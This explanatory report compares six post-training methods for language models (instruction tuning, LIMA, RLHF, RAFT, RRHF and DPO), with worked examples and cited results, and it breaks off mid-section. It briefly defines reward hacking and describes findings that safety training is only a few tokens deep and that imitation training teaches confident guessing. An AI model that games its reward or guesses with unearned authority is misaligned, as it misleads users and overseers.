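# RLHF, instruction tuning, DPO, RAFT, LIMA and RRHF: how six approaches to aligning language models differ

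## What training after pretraining does, and the terms for comparing methods

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text. They run a neural network over an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust it to give a higher probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. They then train the same network on far less data to answer questions and follow instructions, a phase usually called post-training. Much of post-training aims at alignment, which means making the model behave as its users and developers intend.

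The six approaches in this report are different kinds of thing. Instruction tuning trains a model on written answers to instructions. LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is a model tuned on only 1,000 such answers, and its main contribution is a finding about data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a pipeline that turns people's comparisons of answers into a score and trains the model to raise that score. RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) is a loop that retrains a model on the best of its own answers. The other two are loss functions. RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) trains a model to give better answers higher probability than worse ones, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Comparing the six requires some shared vocabulary.

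### What a pretrained model does with a question

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a convention on plant varieties, and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training the same base, gives Bush's name and terms of office in two sentences and stops. Both models produce the right name, but only Tülu responds to the prompt as a question.

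A pretrained model sometimes doesn't answer a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which announced InstructGPT in January 2022, includes a request to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, the pretrained model, continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT explained that people went to the moon and took pictures. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described GPT-3's behavior as "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". The guess is reasonable, since a webpage could easily include such a request in a list of similar exercises.

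So the problem lies in the pretraining objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, points out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the model bigger does not close this gap. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A year earlier, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021), from Google, suggested that pretrained models struggle with bare instructions because such prompts look unlike the pretraining text. The untuned model in that study could not cope with natural instructions, so the researchers used GPT-3's prompts to get a baseline from it.

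Pretraining also causes problems beyond format, because web text comes from people with widely varying goals and levels of skill, and an accurate predictor reproduces the whole range. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have information about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognize common bugs but write code like the rare good programmer in its data. Further training therefore has to select among behaviors that the model can already produce.

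Researchers disagree about how much post-training does beyond selecting among abilities the model already has. In 2022, OpenAI said its procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert is sympathetic to this view, and reports that the Allen Institute raised a small model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 by changing almost nothing except the post-training. But he expects the view to hold only when post-training uses little compute. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experimental run in research on scaling reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

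### Policies, log-probabilities and the reference model

Write x for a prompt and y for a complete response. A language model then amounts to a probability distribution over responses, π(y|x), and researchers borrow the word *policy* for it from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The network never outputs π(y|x) in one go. It outputs a probability for each next token, and the probability of the response is the product of these. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so training works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

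log π(y|x) = log π(y₁|x) + log π(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the response has probability 0.10 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.92 − 0.69 = −2.30 (natural logarithms throughout). Every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality. This is a problem for any method that compares responses by log-probability.

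Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises this sum for a supplied response. A *demonstration* is a response a person has written or picked as the right answer for the model to imitate. Each token contributes its own term to the sum and its own correction to the model. Lambert contrasts this per-token training with RLHF, which judges the response as a whole and can also push the model away from bad responses.

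Pushing on whole responses carries a risk. If the score is only an estimate of quality, training can find responses that exploit its errors and score well without being good, which is *reward hacking*. A common safeguard is a *reference model*, π_ref: a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood after SFT, from which the policy should not stray too far. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has strayed:

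KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The divergence is the average, over all responses, of the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so the direction matters. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) explains why the policy's own probabilities are usually the weights. The divergence is then large wherever the policy favors a response that the reference model almost never gives, and a response that is impossible under the reference model stays impossible.

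Nobody can sum over every possible response of a real model, so in practice training estimates the divergence from sampled responses. It then enters the objective as a *KL penalty*, with a weight β that the developer sets:

maximize: expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, and a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy in the region where the reward estimate is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. RLHF and DPO both optimize this objective, but they do so very differently.

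### Preference pairs, and where responses come from

Picking the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one, which is why so much of this research relies on comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt, one marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Longer rankings can be split into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of four yields six pairs. A pair records which response was better, but not by how much. To score a single response, developers train a *reward model*, a network that learns scores from many such pairs.

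The source of the responses also matters. *On-policy* data are responses sampled from the current model. *Off-policy* data come from anywhere else, such as people, other models, or an earlier version of the same model. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), off-policy data can show a model good behavior that it would seldom produce by itself, while on-policy data train it on the situations it actually gets into, including its own mistakes. For example, a model that has only copied expert solutions has had no practice at continuing from its own wrong first step.

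Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning often use "on-policy" loosely to include responses from the instruction-tuned checkpoint where training began. For example, DPO's standard recipe draws its pairs from the SFT model, so they are on-policy in the loose sense, but in the strict sense they become off-policy as soon as the first update changes the model. To avoid confusion, this report uses the strict sense from here on.

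"On-policy" also differs in meaning from "online", which usually refers to whether new data keep arriving during training. *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) classes InstructGPT as both on-policy and offline. The two labels are compatible because the model writes new responses throughout the reinforcement learning, while the human comparisons come from an existing dataset.

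### Four questions to ask of any method

With these terms, four questions are enough to describe each of the six approaches.

1. Who wrote the response? It may be a person, another model, or the model in training.
2. Who or what judged it? Candidates include the person who selected it as a demonstration, a labeler who compared it with others, and a reward model.
3. What form did the judgement take: an example to copy, a ranking, or a score?
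4. What does the update do with the judgement? It might raise the log-probability of one response, raise one relative to another, or push each response up or down according to its score.

In instruction tuning on human demonstrations, a person writes each response, and the only judgement is the decision to include it. The response serves as an example to copy, and the update raises its log-probability token by token. RAFT uses the same update, but the model writes the responses and a reward model selects the best ones, so the loss function alone doesn't distinguish the two methods. Methods can also share the same data but use it to train different things. One set of preference pairs can train a reward model or, through DPO, the policy itself.

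Zhao and colleagues organize their survey along similar lines. They think the source of the responses often matters more than the mathematical form of the loss. The original papers cannot show whether this is true, because most of them changed the source and the loss together.

### How the six approaches arrived

Wei and colleagues introduced the name "instruction tuning" in 2021 for fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. RLHF is older. Researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and then on text summarization, and Ouyang and colleagues later applied it to a wide range of instructions. To make InstructGPT, they fine-tuned a model on demonstrations (SFT), trained a reward model on rankings, and then used reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). InstructGPT was the default model on OpenAI's API by January 2022, and OpenAI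 released ChatGPT, trained with nearly the same methods, late that year.

Four more papers followed in 2023, RRHF and RAFT in April and LIMA and DPO in May. RRHF, RAFT and DPO were proposed as simpler alternatives to PPO, which in its standard form keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) needed only one or two for RRHF, and estimated that it adds about 30 lines to ordinary SFT code. Dong and colleagues, working independently at the same time, separated sampling, scoring and fine-tuning so that RAFT loads one model at a time. Rafailov and colleagues dropped both the separate reward model and the sampling during training, and described DPO as "substantially simpler to implement and train". These designs clearly save code and memory. It is less clear whether they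 match PPO in quality, and the first papers on them tested models of at most about 7 billion parameters.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples with the standard supervised loss, using no reinforcement learning or preference data. They offered the result as evidence that a strong pretrained model needs very little alignment data, at a time when some instruction-tuning datasets contained millions of examples.

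All four papers suited the mood of 2023. Lambert recalls that many people doubted RLHF was necessary, and that it was popular to say instruction tuning was enough for alignment. But no clearly influential model used DPO until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 did well with it at a lower learning rate.

### A running example

One small example will serve for every method. A model can give only four answers to a certain prompt:

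| Answer | Probability under the starting model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 1 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | −1 |

The model gives better answers lower probabilities, from 0.10 for the best to 0.40 for the worst. Its expected reward is 0.10 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.40 × (−1) = 0.

The true reward is how good each answer really is, and we know it here only because the example specifies it. For a real prompt, it can't be observed directly, and demonstrations, comparisons and reward models all give partial or noisy evidence about it. The example also gives each answer its own adjustable probability, whereas in a real network the same parameters produce every response, so changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. The starting probabilities in the table serve as the reference model for methods that need one. We will apply each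 of the six approaches to these same four answers.

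## Instruction tuning: learning from written answers

Instruction tuning is the simplest of the six approaches because it consists of SFT alone. The loss has hardly changed since 2021, but the answers came first from old research datasets, then from people hired to write them, and then from other language models.

### The loss, and one training step

For a prompt x and a demonstration y, the SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstration, summed over its tokens:

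L_SFT = −log π(y|x) = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. The network processes the prompt and the answer as one sequence, so it also predicts the prompt's own tokens. Developers usually mask these predictions by multiplying their terms in the loss by zero. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-Instruct*, for example. The prompt still affects every prediction about the answer, but the model isn't trained to write prompts.

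Suppose each candidate has a raw score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability. A gradient step raises the demonstrated candidate's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each other candidate's logit in proportion to that candidate's probability. In the running example, the four answers can serve as the candidates. In a real model, this happens at each token of the answer, and the candidates are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

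Say a person writes A as the demonstration. The loss starts at −ln 0.10 = 2.30, and a step of size 1 gives:

| Answer | True reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | +0.9 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| D | −1 | 0.40 | −0.4 | 0.30 |

The loss falls to 1.30 and the expected reward rises from 0 to 0.43. Further steps push A towards probability 1 and the expected reward towards 2. But the calculation does not use the rewards. D lost the most probability because it started with the most, and it would have lost the same amount if it had been the second-best answer. If the person had chosen D as the demonstration, the same procedure would have pushed the expected reward towards −1.

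When a prompt has several demonstrations, the SFT loss is lowest when the model's probability for each answer matches that answer's share of the data. SFT therefore copies mistakes as often as they occur. If nine writers in ten give the correct answer, A, and the tenth mistakenly gives D, a fully trained model gives D a tenth of the time.

### Existing datasets, rewritten as instructions

The first instruction-tuned models learned from answers that already existed. Natural language processing researchers had built hundreds of labeled datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To make FLAN (Finetuned Language Net), Wei and colleagues took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each that turned labeled examples into instructions with answers. They grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task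 and tested performance on each cluster with a model trained without it, so a good score had to come from something more general than practice at that type of task.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" compared FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with 137 billion parameters, with its untuned version and with GPT-3. All three were tested zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt. Averaged over prompt templates, tuning raised accuracy on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, from 41.8% to 77.4%. For French-to-English translation, it raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 7.2 to 35.5. FLAN also beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, though that count uses whichever template did best on a development set. Tuning helped much less on commonsense and coreference tasks that already amount to continuing a text. FLAN beat the untuned model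 on only three of seven such tasks.

To test whether practice on many tasks was enough by itself, Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data. They found that the wording of the instructions did matter. The average score over four held-out clusters dropped from 55.2 to 37.3 with no instructions, and to 47.0 with only a label naming the task and dataset.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. They suggested that learning some 40 tasks might fill a small model's capacity. Later work suggests that the decline was specific to their setup. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google model. It scored 54.3 on unseen tasks, compared with 30.2 for an untuned T5 of 11 billion parameters. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures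 how much of the wording matches a reference answer.

That project was also far larger than FLAN. Its 88 contributors assembled 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition averaging 57 words. Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 757 of them, scored 62.0 on 119 unseen English tasks. InstructGPT, with 16 times the parameters, scored 52.1, and a model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3. Performance kept improving with more training tasks but leveled off at about 64 examples per task.

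Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result with T0, another tuned T5, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They collected prompts from 36 volunteers and encouraged variety in style. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. More prompts per dataset made T0 better and less sensitive to phrasing, whereas extra templates had made almost no difference to FLAN. The two models differed in size, architecture and data, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

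Instruction tuning on public datasets did not guarantee a good assistant. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and tested the resulting models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to an SFT baseline, trained on demonstrations by hired writers, only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model only 26.8%. They preferred InstructGPT to the same baseline 73.4% of the time. A likely reason is that the public datasets didn't match what customers wanted. About 46% of customers' prompts were for open-ended writing and only 3.5% were for classification, while public datasets tend to contain tasks with short answers that are easy to score.

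### Hired writers, then model writers

OpenAI used a screening test to choose 40 contractors, who wrote its demonstrations. The SFT dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. Many came from customers, but the contractors had to write the first ones themselves because people rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. The contractors' answers fit real use much better than rewritten datasets do, but they are expensive, and OpenAI kept them private.

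Self-Instruct was an attempt to do without nearly all of this labor. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks and then had GPT-3, without any instruction tuning, produce the rest in a loop:

1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and have it continue with new ones.
2. Have GPT-3 write an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, it writes the label first and then an input to fit, since otherwise most inputs end up with the same label.
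3. Discard malformed examples and any instruction too similar to one already in the pool, then add the rest and repeat.

The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. On the 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the model's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for an early InstructGPT model. On 252 new instructions modeled on everyday uses, human judges found its answers acceptable 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT's.

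These gains came from surprisingly bad data. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, only 58% of the answers were correct. A model can't learn much new knowledge from its own partly wrong answers, so much of what GPT-3 learned was probably the form of an answer and where to end it. Before tuning, it tended to produce repetitive text and not stop, and it scored only 6.8. The same untuned model scored 45.0 in the earlier Super-NaturalInstructions tests, where the prompt also included two worked examples. Correct answers still helped, since the tuned model improved by another 10% when the researchers had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers.

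Three months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified the pipeline and used a stronger model to write the demonstrations. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated 52,000 of them for less than $500, and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. However, the judges were the five student authors, and the prompts were mostly everyday requests such as emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues also reported that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

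### What a demonstration leaves out

Alpaca's error points to a gap in the training signal, because a demonstration shows one good answer and gives no information about the others. In the example above, B, C and D all lose probability because A gains it, so the model never learns that D is bad or that B is nearly as good as A. Super-NaturalInstructions included wrong answers with explanations, but only in the prompt, so the loss never pushed the model away from them. Adding them left the 3-billion-parameter model's score at 54.3.

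The loss also weights every answer token equally. In a hundred-token paragraph about Tanzania, the name of the capital may take up only one or two tokens, and most of the others concern phrasing and layout. A model can therefore achieve most of the reduction in loss by learning how such paragraphs are usually written.

A third limit is that SFT trains the model on text it did not write. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likens SFT to behavior cloning, an older technique that trains a program to copy an expert's actions. Both suffer from distribution shift, because this off-policy data gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A model with a 1% chance of a slip at each token has a 63% chance of at least one slip in 100 tokens. After a slip, the demonstrations may not cover the model's situation, and further errors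 become more likely.

### Copying a stronger model

By spring 2023 many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some believed their models had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations users had posted online. The results looked excellent at first. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

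On every benchmark of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the models trained on broad conversations did no better than the base model, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help, but a larger base model did. The imitators had learned style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81%, about as often as a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged 98% of the imitator's answers to be authoritative in tone, up from 57%. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss the errors in these answers.

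Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to use them. They also raised the possibility that training a model to imitate a better-informed one does harm, because a model trained on answers containing facts it doesn't know learns to guess confidently.

But the same paper contains the best evidence for the opposing view. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia topics, and trained separate models on only those. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the benchmark.

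| Base model | No imitation | Broad conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Targeted data closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Some of that gain may again come from format, because the benchmark accepts only exact matches and the targeted answers were a few words long. A conversational reply can contain the right answer and still be marked wrong, and the researchers attributed the lower scores in the middle column partly to conversational training data. Still, the result supports a narrower claim than the paper's title: imitation can work when the demonstrations cover the skill the student model needs.

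Developers have since acted on that claim, especially to teach reasoning. According to Jiang and colleagues, small models trained only on web text generally do not work through problems step by step, so researchers prompt larger models for worked solutions and fine-tune the small ones on them. Worked solutions spell out the intermediate steps, so many more of their tokens demonstrate the skill being taught than in the 2023 conversations, and this difference should matter. The survey also found that between 2023 and 2025 researchers moved from buying answers through commercial APIs to generating them with open-weight models.

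Wide adoption is only indirect evidence, since the survey catalogs these projects without isolating what imitation contributed. Many of them add reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Jiang and colleagues warn that models trained with SFT alone may learn basic step-by-step reasoning but struggle with unfamiliar kinds of problems.

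## LIMA: how few examples are enough

LIMA uses the same SFT loss as ordinary instruction tuning and changes only the data. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations that they had carefully selected or written themselves, while Alpaca's developers used 52,000 written by a model.

The running example shows why this could work. Suppose again that nine writers in ten demonstrate answer A and the tenth mistakenly demonstrates D. A fully trained model copies those proportions, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7. Collecting ten times as many demonstrations with the same error rate would leave the reward at 1.7, but removing the mistaken ones would raise it to 2, however few examples were left. A real model also has to answer prompts that nobody demonstrated, though, and this calculation doesn't show how many examples that takes.

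### The 1,000 examples

Three quarters of the data came from websites where people answer each other's questions or requests:

| Source | Examples | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
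| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

Zhou and colleagues took high-scoring questions from 174 Stack Exchange sites, each with its top answer if that answer scored at least 10. They then used automatic filters to remove answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. The votes recorded human preferences, but the team used them only to select examples and did not train on the lower-scoring answers.

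The researchers wrote their own 200 answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. They also included 13 toxic or malicious prompts with answers that fully or partly refused and explained why. The dataset totaled about 750,000 tokens.

The LIMA researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA for 15 epochs, or passes through the data. Developers usually decide when to stop training by watching perplexity on held-out text, a measure of how poorly the model predicts that text. Perplexity got worse as training went on, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers got better. Both can happen because a model can write a good answer without predicting the particular one that a Stack Exchange user wrote. The researchers therefore chose a checkpoint by hand from between the 5th and 10th epochs, based on answers to 50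 held-out prompts.

### How LIMA compared with other chatbots

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of chatbots from April 2023, including DaVinci003 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003), which had been trained with RLHF. In each comparison, they saw one answer from each of two models and either picked the better one or said that neither was significantly better.

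| Opponent | LIMA equal or preferred | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude | 46% | 54% |
| Bard | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% | 35% |

"Equal or preferred" counts ties as well as wins, which makes LIMA look stronger than it was. If two equally good models tied on 30% of prompts, each would be equal or preferred 65% of the time, which is LIMA's figure against DaVinci003. LIMA still won more often than it lost against both DaVinci003 and a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. But the workers strictly preferred GPT-4 on most prompts. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

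Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to another model's. They rated 25 as excellent, 19 as acceptable and 6 as failing to do what the prompt asked. Most of these prompts resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that did not, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed, so LIMA seems to have handled unfamiliar requests well, though the sample is tiny. The researchers also wrote most of the test prompts themselves. Separate groups wrote the training and test prompts, but they had significant contact beforehand, which may have made the test easier.

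The safety results were weaker. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for instance, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied.

A comparison like this measures which answer people like better on everyday, open-ended requests. It includes little that would expose weak math or coding, and a well-presented wrong answer can win. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) shows how misleading the results can be. The study tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA-tuned copy got 14.7% right and the math-tuned copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers with LIMA's own comparison prompt, it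 preferred the LIMA-tuned copy 84.4% of the time and the math-tuned copy 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did better on questions that require combining two facts, where it favored the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. People might have noticed more of the math errors, but crowd workers had also missed factual errors in the imitation study by Gudibande and colleagues.

### Diversity, quality and quantity

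To find out which properties of the data mattered, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets, usually of 2,000 examples, and had ChatGPT grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

Quality made a clear difference. A model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data scored half a point higher than one trained on unfiltered data. Diversity seemed to matter as well, since filtered Stack Exchange data also beat wikiHow, where the answers are good but every prompt asks how to do something. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the two sites differ in other ways. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no visible difference to the score.

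The last result is the most striking, but it depends heavily on the grading scale. To earn a 6, an answer had to be easy to follow, with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn to write lists from a few examples, and after that the scale can register little else that it learns. The flat line is therefore good evidence that more examples soon stop improving presentation, but poor evidence about reasoning or knowledge.

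A few added examples could still make a large difference when they taught the model something the other examples had not. LIMA's original data contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 live chats the model failed to follow a prompt within three turns. The researchers then added 30 dialogues and trained again from the pretrained model. The share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Adding six examples with unusual formatting requirements also enabled LIMA to write a marketing plan with a specified set of sections, although the data contained no marketing plans.

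### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches the model which of its many learned formats to use with people. If this is right, they add, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

The hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from, and the addition is about how much data it takes to bring them out. The first could be true without the second, because a pretrained model might have all the knowledge it needs to solve a type of problem and still need many thousands of examples to use that knowledge reliably.

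If a model learns most of what it needs in pretraining, a good prompt might be able to replace fine-tuning. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first tested how much fine-tuning changes. They had Llama 2 Chat write answers, then checked how highly the untuned Llama 2 ranked each token given the same preceding text. The untuned model ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens it ranked lower expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

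They then wrote a prompt called URIAL, made up of general instructions and three example answers in the style of a polished chatbot, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT models graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety:

| Base model | Tuned version | Untuned, with URIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.47 | 4.33 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.67 | 4.74 |

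For the two stronger base models, three examples in a prompt did as well as the developers' fine-tuning. The test was again mostly chat, and Lin and colleagues note that fine-tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Counting changed tokens can also understate the effect of fine-tuning. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model has to add pastry costs of $204, $160 and $330. Llama 2 Chat correctly answers $694. A partly tuned model lists the same three subtotals but gets one digit of the total wrong, answering $894.

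Chen and colleagues made the partly tuned model by retraining only the output layer of the untuned Llama 2 to imitate Llama 2 Chat. The output layer is the last step, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. This retraining recovered all of the gain in safety, but on average only 58% of the gain in math and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. By their measure, much of alignment is superficial, but a good part of the improvement in math is not.

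Safety training looks especially shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. When they started an untuned model's answer with a few words of refusal, it looked nearly as safe as a tuned model. They suggest this is because nobody writes demonstrations that begin by complying with a harmful request and then turn into a refusal, so training has no opportunity to affect later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

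But even a shallow change has to feature prominently in the examples. When Chen and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's data, its rate of unsafe answers to harmful questions rose from 0.66 to 0.84. With the URIAL prompt, the rate fell to 0.07. One of URIAL's three examples deals with a morally sensitive request, and the prompt's instructions stress social responsibility, while refusals make up just over 1% of LIMA's data.

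### Small datasets for reasoning

In early 2025, two projects suggested that the hypothesis might hold for hard problems as well as chat. Both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 difficult problems for strong high school students.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817 with detailed, carefully checked solutions. Fine-tuning on these raised the model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1%, while fine-tuning the same original model on 100,000 problems with ordinary solutions lowered its score to 6.5%. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions, with reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. After 26 minutes of fine-tuning on 16 processors, their model scored 50.0%, or 56.7% when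 they made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. A grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the model probably learned more about how to work through a problem than about the answers.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from s1 that the ability to reason is latent in the pretrained weights. The best support for this is Ye and colleagues' comparison with Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size and design whose pretraining data were weaker in math and code. It scored only 10.0% after training on the same 817 examples, so their effect evidently depended on something the newer model already had.

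That may not all have come from pretraining. Both projects started from an "Instruct" model, which Alibaba had already post-trained, so the 817 or 1,000 examples added to a much larger set. Some of LIMO's solutions came from DeepSeek R1, which had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. LIMO's model needed few examples partly because R1's training had already done the compute-intensive search for good ones.

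More data also continued to help, at least when the data were good. Muennighoff and colleagues gained little from training on their full pool of 59,000 examples, which looks like the plateau LIMA reported. But a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, also with SFT alone, scored 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could match that. Small differences between these scores mean little, because each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points and the same starting model scored 16.5% in the LIMO tests but 26.7% in the s1 paper.

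### Where more training keeps helping

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the claim about quantity directly. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for math, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps, and measured the results with standard benchmarks. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

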